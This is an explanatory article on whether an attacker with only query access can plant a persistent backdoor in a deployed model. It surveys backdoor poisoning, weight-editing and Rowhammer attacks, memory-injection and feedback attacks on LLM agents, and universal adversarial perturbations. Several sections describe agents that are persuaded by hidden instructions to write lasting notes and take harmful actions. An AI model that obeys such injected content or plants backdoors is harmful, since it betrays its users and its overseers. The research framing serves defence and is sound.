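# Can an attacker who can only query a deployed model plant a persistent backdoor in it?

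## What is a backdoor, and what can an attacker with only query access do?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour planted by an attacker that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a patch on an image, a phrase in a text, or even a topic of conversation. Most research on backdoors assumes that the attacker can corrupt the training data or alter the model itself before it is deployed. Most people who might want to harm a commercial model have only query access, which means they can send inputs to the deployed model and see its outputs, but have no access to its weights, code or training data. Whether query access is ever enough to plant a lasting backdoor depends on how models learn and what happens to the inputs users send.

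### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label, and the most probable label is its answer. A language model works similarly on text. It computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, picks a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats.

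Training sets the weights. The developer gathers examples x₁, x₂, … with their correct answers z₁, z₂, … and chooses a loss function L, a measure of how far an output lies from the right answer. Writing F for the network, an algorithm then adjusts the weights, in many small steps, to make the total

L(F(x₁), z₁) + L(F(x₂), z₂) + …

as small as it can. Nothing in the procedure separates honest examples from dishonest ones. If enough pictures of dogs with a red dot in the corner carry the label "cat", the weights that minimise the loss will be weights that turn a red dot into "cat".

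Inference is the use of a trained model on new inputs. The model's weights usually don't change during inference, and a model whose weights stay fixed is called frozen. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), likewise separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at deployment. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data a model learns from, so they belong to training, while evasion attacks use inputs crafted to make a finished model give wrong outputs, so they belong to deployment.

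### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers show whether a backdoor attack has worked. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, define them for a classifier roughly as follows, where Δ is the trigger and t the label that the attacker wants:

- Clean data accuracy is the share of test inputs x, none of them containing the trigger, for which F(x) is the correct label.
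- Attack success rate is the share of test inputs x for which F(x + Δ) = t, that is, which the model assigns to the attacker's label once they carry the trigger.

Clean accuracy should be close to that of an honestly trained model, and the attack success rate should be high. Gao and colleagues put the attack success rate near 100% when the attacker controls the whole of training. Neither number means much alone. For example, a network that labels every sign a speed limit has a perfect attack success rate, but it is useless because it misreads every other kind of sign. High clean accuracy keeps a backdoor hidden, because a customer who tests the model on ordinary samples will find nothing wrong.

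Both numbers also depend on the test set. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to give speech-recognition models a backdoor triggered by the natural voice of one person, the actor Judi Dench. One of the models, Whisper-medium, then transcribed 90.2% of her held-out recordings as "I am hacked", against 1.7% of recordings of other speakers. On a collection of audiobook readings that the researchers had also used in the fine-tuning, the share of wrongly transcribed words rose only from 3.46% to 4.15%. On a collection they had not used, it about doubled, from 6.69% to 13.24%, so a buyer who tested on that collection would have had reason to investigate.

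### BadNets

In the historical example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a customer pays an outside party, the attacker, to train a network. She checks the network's accuracy on her own samples and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits and a standard network that read them with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random portion of the training images, lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (which is always dark in the originals), and gave the copies false labels. They then trained the network on the enlarged set without adding any parts to it. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, and for each, the trained network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the marked test images. Its error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when marked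 images made up only a tenth of the training data.

The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs and three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Gu and colleagues superimposed each trigger on training images of stop signs and relabelled those images as speed limits. The three resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. With the bomb as trigger, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. A single photograph doesn't show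 how often the attack would work on real signs.

In a further experiment, a second victim downloaded the backdoored network and adapted it to Swedish signs by retraining the last layers on clean images and leaving the earlier ones unchanged. The adapted network scored 74.9% on unmarked Swedish signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A clean network adapted the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so little of the drop came from the sticker covering part of the sign. The attack aimed to cause any wrong answer, not a particular one. The attacker could strengthen it by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger. A factor of 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on unmarked ones.

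Stickers can also fool networks that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an untampered model gets it wrong. The attacker must find an alteration that the model is already vulnerable to, whereas someone who makes a backdoor can choose any trigger and train the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore treat adversarial inputs, including universal perturbations that work on many images, as exploiting bugs in untampered models.

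### Levels of access

The attacker in BadNets could do anything to the training process, down to setting weights by hand. Most attackers can do much less. From least to most, the levels of access are these:

1. Labels only. The attacker submits an input and gets back the bare answer, such as "spam" or "stop sign".
2. Scores or text. The attacker also gets the probabilities behind the answer or, from a language model, generated text, sometimes with the probability of each fragment.
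3. Queries plus a feedback button. The attacker can also rate the answers, and the provider may later train on the ratings.
4. A hosted fine-tuning service. The attacker uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them.
5. Training data. The attacker can insert or change examples in the material from which the developer trains the model.
6. Weights. The attacker can change the model's numbers directly, or get a victim to install a doctored copy.

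Query access covers the first three levels. The lower two differ mainly in how fast an attacker can work. An attacker who sees scores can change an input slightly, watch how the probability changes, and estimate which direction leads to a wrong answer. An attacker who sees only labels has to search along the boundary where the answer changes. According to NIST, recent methods of both kinds typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. These attacks find an input that fools the model, but they don't change a frozen model's weights.

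An attacker who uses the feedback button is a borderline case of query-only access. Rated answers can end up in a training set, so the button arguably gives access to training data, but the attacker's control is much narrower than that suggests. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model always writes the answer. The attacker therefore can't write a false statement into the training data directly, and has to coax the model into producing it and then reward the result. This takes only controls that the product offers to every user, and the provider decides whether the ratings ever alter the weights. Excluding this attacker by definition would beg the question of whether query access is enough to plant a backdoor.

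NIST lists public fine-tuning interfaces under "model control", together with openly available weights, even though customers reach them over the internet, as they would a query interface, and need no special relationship with the developer. That seems right, because the customer writes both the question and the wanted answer, and the service changes the weights accordingly. A customer who plants a backdoor this way shows only that training can plant backdoors, which BadNets had already established. The altered model is also normally the customer's own, so the provider's other users never encounter it.

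Attacks at the top two levels remain an active concern. NIST notes that some training sets are lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to run an attacker's code through coding agents. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a method called Lazarus, which implants a backdoor through small changes to a model. An agent built on the altered model executes the attacker's command when the trigger appears. The method needs no retraining, but it does require access to the model itself.

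### Three questions about persistence

"Persistent" can mean several things, and an attack may be persistent in one sense and not in another.

An effect counts as persistent only if it can appear when the attacker is no longer sending anything. A user who gets a chatbot to ignore its instructions has changed one conversation, and the change ends with that conversation. Saving a successful input and sending it again next week doesn't make the effect persistent either, because the attacker has stored the input but the system hasn't retained any change.

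Persistent changes differ in whether they affect other users. A false note in one account's saved memory may last for months but mislead only that account's owner. If the note is in a store shared by all users, it could mislead any of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor survives a model update, even when the attacker has full access to training. The BadNets backdoor survived retraining in a weakened form. Krčo and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on clean data removed their voice-activated backdoor, but NIST cites work in which backdoors persisted through both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Retraining alone does not change records that a system keeps outside the weights, so a planted memory could in principle remain after the model that first stored it is replaced.

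### The usual view, and the recent challenge to it

Researchers have generally held that planting a backdoor requires access to data, code or weights. Gao and colleagues list six places where one can enter: the software libraries used in training, an outsourced trainer, a pretrained model, data collection, collaborative training among many parties, and the deployed model. The attacks they describe on deployed models require more than query access, because they flip bits of the stored weights through hardware faults, for instance from another program on the same server. According to NIST's taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data, to plant the response, and test data, to present the trigger. Krčo and colleagues have since removed the need to control test data, because the victim supplies the trigger by speaking, but they still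 needed control of the training data.

An attacker who can only query a deployed classifier can sometimes activate a backdoor already in it. For example, anyone could activate the one in BadNets with a Post-it note. As late as October 2026, *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) called it "commonly accepted" that such an attacker cannot activate a backdoor, but that claim is too strong. The claim worth testing is that such an attacker cannot plant one. Cerreta and Costa do not dispute this. Their method uses queries to exploit tendencies already in the model, and they say explicitly that it installs nothing.

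Two papers from 2025 dispute it for systems that store past interactions or train on user feedback. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked AI agents that retrieve stored interactions as examples for later tasks. Using only queries, they got the agents to store misleading records, which then corrupted how the agents handled other users' requests. The attack assumes that all users share one memory or that the attacker can pose as the victim. Hillel and colleagues claim that a single user with prompts and a feedback button can lastingly change what a language model tells everyone. Their evidence comes from models they trained on simulated logs of user feedback, and the attack needs a provider who trains on such feedback without filtering it out.

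## Can queries change a model whose weights are frozen?

Queries don't change a frozen model's weights, so they can't plant a backdoor there. Ruling out a backdoor entirely also requires considering everything else that can shape an answer. A deployed system may have stored state, which consists of chat histories, saved notes, documents, or standing instructions that it adds to every request.

### The argument

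Write θ for the weights, s for the stored state and x for an input. The system is then a function H:

(y, s′) = H(θ, s, x)

Here y is the answer and s′ is the stored state afterwards. Language models generate text partly at random, so θ, s and x together determine a probability distribution over answers, and y is one sample from it.

Now suppose the system has an attacker and a victim among its users. Split the stored state into two parts. Let v be everything stored that can affect the victim's answers, now or later, and let a be the rest, such as the attacker's own chat history. Assume that the attacker's queries change neither θ nor v. The argument then runs as follows:

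1. Before the attack, the victim's answer to x has the distribution P(y | θ, v, x). The part a doesn't appear, because by definition it can't affect the victim.
2. The attacker sends a query. The system answers it and may change a, but θ and v stay as they were.
3. The victim's distribution is therefore still P(y | θ, v, x).
4. The attacker's next query starts from the same θ and v, so steps 2 and 3 apply to it too, and to every query after it. After a million queries the distribution is what it was before the first.
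5. The victim may send requests in between, and these may change v. But the new v depends only on θ, the old v and the victim's own input, so it would have changed in the same way without the attacker.

Nothing here depends on how clever the queries are, or even on the system being a neural network. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the general property for computers with many users and called it noninterference. They describe a computer as a set of states, with one function that gives the next state after a user's command and another that gives what each user sees. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if, for every possible sequence of commands w and every user u in the other group,

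out(w, u) = out(p(w), u)

where p(w) is the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. If attackers don't interfere with victims, a victim can't tell a system that has received a million attack queries from one that has received none.

Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language-model agents by comparing two runs that have the same user inputs and random draws but different untrusted content in memory. Their system hides untrusted content from the agent until a person or a checking program confirms it. They prove that the agent behaves identically in both runs if the confirmation step displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both. They let the agent use confirmed content because an agent that could never use outside information from its memory would fail at many legitimate tasks. Protection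 therefore depends on the confirmation step, where a wrong decision can still let an attack through.

The argument covers one request at a time, so it leaves out effects of simultaneous traffic, such as a flood of queries that slows the server for everyone. Those effects stop when the traffic does. The argument also applies only when the victim's input, x, is fixed. An attacker who sticks something on a road sign, or hides text in a web page that the victim asks a chatbot to summarise, changes x. The victim may then get a different answer long after the attacker has gone, although the system still treats any given input as before.

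### Why a write path is necessary but not sufficient

Conversely, if the attacker's queries still affect the distribution of the victim's answers to the same inputs after the attacker has stopped sending anything, then some query must have changed θ or v. A persistent backdoor planted through queries therefore requires a write path, which is any route by which an input changes something the system will use when it answers later. Some systems have a write path by design, because they adapt their weights while answering, train on users' ratings or keep memories.

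An attacker needs more than a write path to plant a backdoor. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes three steps in an attack on an agent: attacker-influenced content enters a persistent file or other store, later reaches the agent at a point where it can make decisions, and then causes a high-risk action. The attack fails if any step fails. For instance, a provider might log every query for billing, but if no model ever reads the log, malicious instructions in it have no effect.

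Stored content can also reach the model and still fail to change what it does. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured how often this happens with personal assistants that load a file of saved notes at the start of each session. Their attacker is an outsider who hides an instruction in something the assistant reads, such as an email, and then leaves. In a later session the user makes an ordinary request on a related subject. Xu and colleagues write the attack's success as a product:

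P(success) = P(planted) × P(triggered | planted)

With GLM-5 as the assistant's model, 9 of 36 attacks planted an instruction in the notes, but only 4 led to the harmful action. GLM-5 never questioned the planted notes, but it asked the user to confirm before sending data to addresses that looked external, and it skipped the action when no confirmation came. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 of 36 attacks planted an instruction, and all 8 took effect in at least one of five later sessions. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some models offer little protection once an instruction is in the notes.

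### What queries do yield

Queries give an attacker information about the model. The attacker can collect its inputs and outputs and train a surrogate, a separate network that approximately copies the model and whose weights the attacker can inspect. The attacker can use those weights to calculate which small changes to an input would alter the surrogate's answer, then try the altered inputs on the original model. The attacker can also query the original directly to search for inputs that fool it.

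Either way, the attacker finds a weakness that the original model already had. The attacker could plant a backdoor in the surrogate, but the victim's requests still go to the original. The backdoor would affect the victim only if the victim adopted the surrogate, as the customer in BadNets adopted the attacker's network.

An input that fools the model can keep working for as long as the model is in service, because the weights don't change. Freezing a model protects it from tampering but also preserves its flaws.

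### Triggers taught inside one conversation

A user can teach a frozen language model a trigger without changing its weights. Through in-context learning, language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to build a backdoor. In one task, the prompt contains several film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. Zhao and colleagues added the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative examples and left all the labels correct. The model learned to associate the sentence with the negative label, and then labelled positive reviews negative when they contained it.

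The attack worked well on the older open models tested. With OPT-13B, 93.18% of the triggered reviews got the attacker's label, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.52%, slightly above its 92.04% with clean examples. In another version, the trigger was the wording of the prompt around the examples, so the attacker didn't need to alter the review. This version succeeded 100% of the time, but accuracy fell to 90.17%. Across three datasets, attacks on the OPT family succeeded 95.0% of the time on average.

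This behaviour fits the definition of a backdoor while the examples remain in the prompt, but the examples are part of the input x. A chatbot seems to remember what a user said ten messages ago because the software includes the earlier messages in the input for each new answer. A new conversation, whether with the same user or another, starts without those messages. Xu and colleagues write, "Between sessions, a bare LLM forgets everything." *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) notes that an injected instruction typically lasts for one session if the agent has no persistent memory, and that an attack on the weights has to get through a separate update path.

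Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole deployment, including the examples, while users can only submit queries. In that setting the trigger would persist and reach every user, because the system would add the poisoned examples to each request. The examples would then be part of v, but the attacker would have used far more than query access to write them. The attacker in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) changes the weights, aiming for a backdoor that works even when users choose their own prompt format and examples.

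### Attacks that write to the weights

An attacker who can write to a model's weights may need little else to plant a backdoor. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) overwrite a narrow subnetwork of a deployed image classifier. Their attacker has permission to modify the model's file or its copy in memory, knows the network's architecture, and has a small number of unlabelled images like those the model handles, but doesn't need to know the existing weights.

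The attacker first trains a tiny separate network B, often just one channel wide, to detect the trigger. Training makes the following quantity small on average over the sample images:

B(x)² + λ(B(x + Δ) − c)²

Here Δ is the trigger, c is a large number such as 20, and λ weights the second term. The trained B outputs about 0 for ordinary images and about 20 for images with the trigger. The attacker then picks an equally narrow strip running through the victim's network, replaces its weights with those of B, and sets the connections between the strip and the rest of the network to zero. The attacker also connects the strip's output to the score for the target label. Suppose a picture of a car scores 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird". The strip adds almost nothing without the trigger, but with the trigger it adds 20 to "bird", which then beats "car" 22 to 8.

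On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack had a median success rate of 100% against the VGG-16 architecture, and median accuracy on clean images fell by 0.24 percentage points. Against MobileNet-V2, the attack succeeded on 99.65% of triggered images, but clean accuracy fell by 9.37 points because losing a strip damages a much smaller network more. That drop would make the tampering easier to notice. Since the method ignores the existing weights, one fixed script can attack any copy of a given architecture.

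Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested whether a general-purpose language model could do the editing itself. They gave five language models a target network's weights and a description of the backdoor they wanted, but the models couldn't run the target, compute its gradients or see examples of its task. GPT-6 Astra planted backdoors in all three targets, each with a 100% attack success rate. It changed six weights in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99%. In a version of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned to sort news articles, Astra changed 119,300 weights, about 0.02% of the total. The word "flag" at the end of an article then made the model label it "Sports", while clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%.

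The failures in this study are further evidence that changing a model's weights is not enough for a successful attack. Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million numbers in the same Qwen model, nearly a hundred times as many as Astra, but the attack success rate only rose from 0.94% to 0.99%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted a backdoor in an image classifier, but the classifier's clean accuracy dropped from 91.96% to 69.47%. The study reports results for the edited models that the editors returned, so its figures don't show how often a new request would succeed.

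Wang, Lu and Li assume an attacker who can write to the weights before the model is distributed or deployed. They say they don't assume anyone can get this access through a public inference interface.

### When a query becomes a write

A flaw in the server's software could provide that access. Many vision systems use a software library to decode incoming images before passing them to the model. Qi and colleagues point to a flaw in one such library, NVIDIA's NVJPEG, that let an attacker write outside the memory set aside for the image and so run commands on the machine. The attacker could then replace the strip of weights. If the system accepts images from the public, the attack could begin with what looks like an ordinary query.

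Hardware faults can also change a model's weights. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, used this to plant backdoors in image classifiers on a server whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. Across six configurations, the attack success rate averaged 88.9%, with clean accuracy at 86.3%. The attacker can't flip just any bit, because only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable and their positions differ from one device to the next (*ROBBIN*, 2026). Wang, Roy and Fei therefore designed each backdoor around the flips their memory allowed, and moved the chosen weights onto the vulnerable cells. To do this, their attacker runs a program on the same machine and pauses the victim's process at two precise moments, neither of which a customer who only sends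 queries can do.

The argument assumes that the attacker's queries don't change θ or v, so these attacks don't refute it. They do show that a running system can violate this assumption even when its design satisfies it. Goguen and Meseguer made the same point in 1982, writing that besides proving a design secure, one must also verify that the code follows it, including in how it handles memory.

If an agent can edit files, an attacker can make a lasting change without exploiting a flaw. In the assistants that Xu and colleagues tested, the agent can write to its own notes file with an ordinary tool, and the software adds that file to the standing instructions of every later session. The agent can also add jobs to a task list, which the software prompts it to carry out every 30 minutes, even when no user is present. The attacker can't open either file but can persuade the agent to write to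 it. The weights stay frozen, and the lasting change is entirely in v.

This case confirms that persistence requires a write path, and it shows that queries can have lasting effects even when the weights are frozen. The argument's assumption can be checked for each product by listing everything the system reads when it answers a victim and asking whether another user's request could have changed it. This makes the argument useful even though it treats every successful attack as a broken assumption, and so can't be refuted by one. However, the argument can't show that any particular product is safe.

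## How does a universal adversarial perturbation differ from a backdoor?

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small change that, when added to most inputs, makes an untampered model give a different answer. It can look exactly like a backdoor from the outside, because in both cases adding one fixed pattern to almost any picture makes the model misclassify it. But an attacker can find a UAP with queries alone, whereas planting a backdoor in the weights of a frozen model requires write access to them. A single pattern that fools a deployed model on nearly every input therefore doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the model.

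### The definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea for image classifiers. Let F be the classifier, x a natural image drawn at random, and u a perturbation of the same size as the image. Then u is universal if it meets two conditions:

‖u‖ ≤ ε

P(F(x + u) ≠ F(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition keeps the perturbation small by limiting its norm ‖u‖, for example the largest change to any single pixel value, to ε. The second requires that adding u change the predicted label on at least a share 1 − δ of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the share of images whose label changes the fooling rate. It counts a change to any other label, so a high fooling rate is easier to reach than a high attack success rate for a backdoor, which counts only the label that the attacker picked.

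### Finding one with gradients

An attacker who has the weights can calculate gradients, which give the direction in which a change to the pixels alters the model's output fastest. The original algorithm uses them as follows:

1. Start with u = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Take an image x and check whether F(x + u) still equals F(x).
3. If it does, find the smallest further change r that pushes x + u over the boundary into another label, and replace u with u + r.
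4. If u now breaks the size limit, replace it with the nearest perturbation that respects the limit.
5. Move on to the next image, and go through the set again until u fools the desired share of it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this algorithm on 10,000 training images, with perturbations limited to 10 on a pixel scale that runs to 255. They tested each perturbation on 50,000 images that weren't used to compute it. The perturbations fooled VGG-F on 93.7% of these images, CaffeNet on 93.3%, ResNet-152 on 84.0%, GoogLeNet on 78.9%, VGG-16 on 78.3% and VGG-19 on 77.8%. These networks date from the mid-2010s, so the results don't indicate how vulnerable a current model is. A perturbation computed from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet more than 30% of the time, even though at least half of the network's 1,000 classes had no example among those images.

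The corrections for different images don't cancel out because they point in related directions. The researchers calculated the shortest way across the boundary for many separate images and found that these directions were strongly correlated. On CaffeNet, a random perturbation of a given length fooled 10% of images. One of the same length, drawn from a space spanned by 100 of the main boundary-crossing directions, fooled nearly 38%, and the UAP fooled 85%. The network therefore has a relatively small set of directions in which most images are fragile, and these come from ordinary training.

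### Finding one without the weights

An attacker without the weights can compute a UAP on a surrogate and try it on the target, although perturbations are often less effective on a different model. The attacker can also search for a UAP by querying the target directly. If the model returns scores, the attacker can use them to estimate gradients, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes. *You Only Query Once* (2021) applied black-box queries to universal perturbations.

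An attacker can build a universal perturbation even if the model returns only labels. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) showed this on small photographs. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a striped pattern step by step, because the early layers of image networks respond strongly to stripes. At each step they tried adding and subtracting a diagonal line of pixels, and kept whichever version changed more labels. They report success against Microsoft Azure and laboratory networks.

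Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023), in *Decision-BADGE*, made the search more efficient by measuring how much better one direction is than its opposite. The attacker draws a random step s, in which every pixel goes up or down by the same small amount, and applies both u + s and u − s to a batch of images. Writing A for the share of the batch that the model still labels correctly, the attacker computes

g = (A(u − s) − A(u + s)) / γ

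where γ is a constant that sets the scale. If adding s does more damage than subtracting it, g is positive and the attacker moves u towards s. If it does less, the attacker moves u the other way. A single label is a crude yes or no, but the share over a batch varies almost continuously, so it can stand in for the missing gradient. A running average over many steps smooths out the noise.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the resulting perturbations succeeded on 85.88% of images against ResNet-18, 63.53% against VGG-19 and 88.06% against MobileNet-V2. The gradient-based method of 2016 succeeded on 73.99%, 29.36% and 71.54%. However, the perturbations of Yu and colleagues were between 12% and 44% larger, so the comparison doesn't show that labels are more useful to an attacker than weights. The search took about 156,000 updates, each requiring labels for a whole batch of images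 under two versions of the perturbation, and a provider who watches for unusual traffic might well notice it. Once the attacker has found a UAP, though, using it on further images takes no more searching.

### A linear example

A model simple enough to work out by hand shows the difference in mechanism. Suppose that it adds up 1,000 weighted features,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

and answers "yes" when the score s(x) is above zero. Honest training has given every weight the value 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each feature by at most 0.05. The best choice is to raise the features with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. Each feature then contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and all 1,000 together raise the score by 0.5.

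The shift is the same for every x, so the perturbation is universal. The perturbation turns every "no" with a score between −0.5 and 0 into a "yes". The attacker cannot choose its direction, because the signs of the weights determine it. If its signs were chosen at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be only √1000 × 0.0005, or about 0.016.

Suppose the model also has a feature b that is zero in all clean data, like the always-dark corner pixel in BadNets. An attacker who can write to the weights or poison the training data gives b a weight of 5. On clean inputs this adds 5 × 0 = 0, so no output changes and no test on clean data can reveal the backdoor. When the attacker sets b to 1, the score rises by 5, ten times as much as with the UAP. The attacker could also have used any other feature that is zero in clean data, or a weight of −5 to force a "no".

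Further training on clean data does nothing to this weight. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss L, and by the chain rule

∂L/∂w_b = L′(s(x)) · x_b

Since x_b is zero for every clean example, the derivative is zero too, and the weight is still 5 after a million steps. An example that contained the trigger with its correct label would produce a gradient, but the defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't supply such an example.

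Weight decay is the exception. Many training procedures shrink every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, whether or not the data call for it. With learning rate η and decay rate λ, the backdoor weight after n steps is

5(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

If η and λ are both 0.01, each step removes a ten-thousandth of the weight, so w_b is still 4.52 after 1,000 steps. Halving it takes about 6,900 steps, and reducing the trigger's effect to the UAP's 0.5 takes about 23,000. The useful weights also shrink, but training on clean data keeps restoring them, while it does nothing to restore w_b. Weight decay would therefore eventually remove the backdoor, but a short round of fine-tuning would barely affect it.

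This is an extreme case. In a real network, the trigger usually acts through neurons that clean inputs also use, so clean examples produce some gradient there. That may be how further fine-tuning removed Krčo and colleagues' voice-activated backdoor.

### Would the trigger have worked anyway?

The two attacks solve opposite optimisation problems. To find a UAP, the attacker holds the weights fixed and searches over perturbations. To make a backdoor, the attacker holds the trigger fixed and searches over weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, write the second problem as a sum of two losses. In the notation used earlier, with trigger Δ and target label t, training minimises

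Σ L(F(x), z) + Σ L(F(x + Δ), t)

where the first sum runs over clean examples and the second over poisoned ones. The first keeps the model useful, and the second makes the trigger work.

This suggests a test for telling the two apart: would the trigger work on a model trained in the same way without the attacker? Write S for the attack success rate. The attacker's contribution is then

S(attacked model) − S(clean model)

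A large difference in how well the trigger works on the two models indicates a backdoor. If it works equally well on both, it exploits a weakness that ordinary training produced. In the linear example, the UAP has its full effect of 0.5 on both models because the 1,000 weights came from honest data. The backdoor trigger has almost no effect on the clean model because training left w_b at its starting value near zero.

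Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, include this condition in their description of pixel-pattern backdoors, requiring that the normal model still classify the marked image correctly. Their attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss during training, without seeing the data or the finished model. In one experiment, the attacker aimed to make a ResNet-18 network label any photograph "hen" when a single pixel was altered. The altered pixel worked on 0% of images with the clean network and 99% with the backdoored one, while ordinary accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.9%.

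Another of their experiments shows why the clean model's rate should be subtracted. They trained a classifier of film reviews to call any review positive if it mentioned the director Ed Wood. The backdoored model did so 98% of the time, but the clean model already did so 53% of the time, so the backdoor added 45 percentage points.

Querying a frozen model doesn't change it, so the attacked model and the clean model are the same, and any trigger has the same effect on both. A trigger that the attacker finds, however striking, already worked before the attack.

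The test is harder to apply to a model obtained from elsewhere, because it requires a clean model for comparison. Retraining on trusted data may not produce one. If the attacker tampered with the training code, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, retraining with that code plants the same backdoor again. Two clean training runs can also differ by chance, so it would be better to compare against several clean models.

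### How the two compare in practice

Gao and colleagues suggest that a universal perturbation may be viewed as a "ghost" backdoor, one that has a similar effect but is an intrinsic property of the model, even a clean one. They note that an attacker can choose a backdoor trigger freely, whereas a universal perturbation depends on the model, and that a trigger usually succeeds much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

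Being able to choose the trigger is a major advantage for a backdoor attacker. The trigger can be something that already occurs in the world, such as a director's name, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. It can also be something that people won't notice. Li and colleagues replaced a few letters of a comment with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е" for the Latin "e". The language model treated the altered words as unknown symbols, which made them a strong signal. When 3% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger got toxic comments past a filter at least 97% of the time. Gao and colleagues add that when the trigger is placed in a physical scene, a backdoor holds up better to changes of viewpoint and lighting.

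Published success rates alone can't settle the second difference. The 78% to 94% for the original UAPs and the 99% for the single-pixel backdoor come from different networks, and the UAPs only needed to cause some change of label, which is easier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most images ended up with one of a few dominant labels, which the algorithm had not targeted. An attacker can search for a UAP that produces a chosen label, but that is harder than causing any change of label. So the gap is probably wider than the raw figures suggest.

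Whether the trigger or the UAP is the smaller change depends on how you measure size. In the linear example, the trigger changes one feature by 1, while the UAP changes 1,000 features by at most 0.05 each. If the attacker could raise the trigger feature by only 0.05, the score would move by 0.25, half as much as with the UAP. Backdoors have the advantage when the attacker can make a large change to a small part of the input, which is why stickers and single pixels are such common triggers.

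Backdoors also allow a wider range of behaviour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to read two-digit numbers and gave it two triggers, one that made it add the digits and one that made it multiply them. Given a picture of 73, the network outputs 10 with the first trigger and 21 with the second. Each trigger worked about 95% of the time, compared with 10% and 1% for a clean network. They also trained a network to count the faces in a photograph, but to identify four particular people instead when one pixel was turned off. It identified them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 4% for a clean network. In the adversarial examples they know of that make an untampered model perform a different task, the perturbation covers almost 90% of the image.

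Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider a pixel-pattern backdoor worse than a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) for an attacker who only wants wrong labels, because the backdoor requires changing both the model and the input, while a UAP requires changing only the input. Their argument is especially strong for an attacker who has only query access and so can't change the model. A backdoor is worth the extra work when the attacker needs a tiny or natural trigger, a reliable choice of output, or behaviour that no perturbation of a clean model would produce.

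The remedies differ too. A defender who finds the backdoor in the linear example can set w_b to zero, and the model will perform exactly as well as before on clean data. Retraining without the attacker's data or code also removes the backdoor. Neither step helps against the UAP, whose effect is ε(|w₁| + … + |w₁₀₀₀|). Reducing that effect requires shrinking weights that the model uses to make predictions on clean data.

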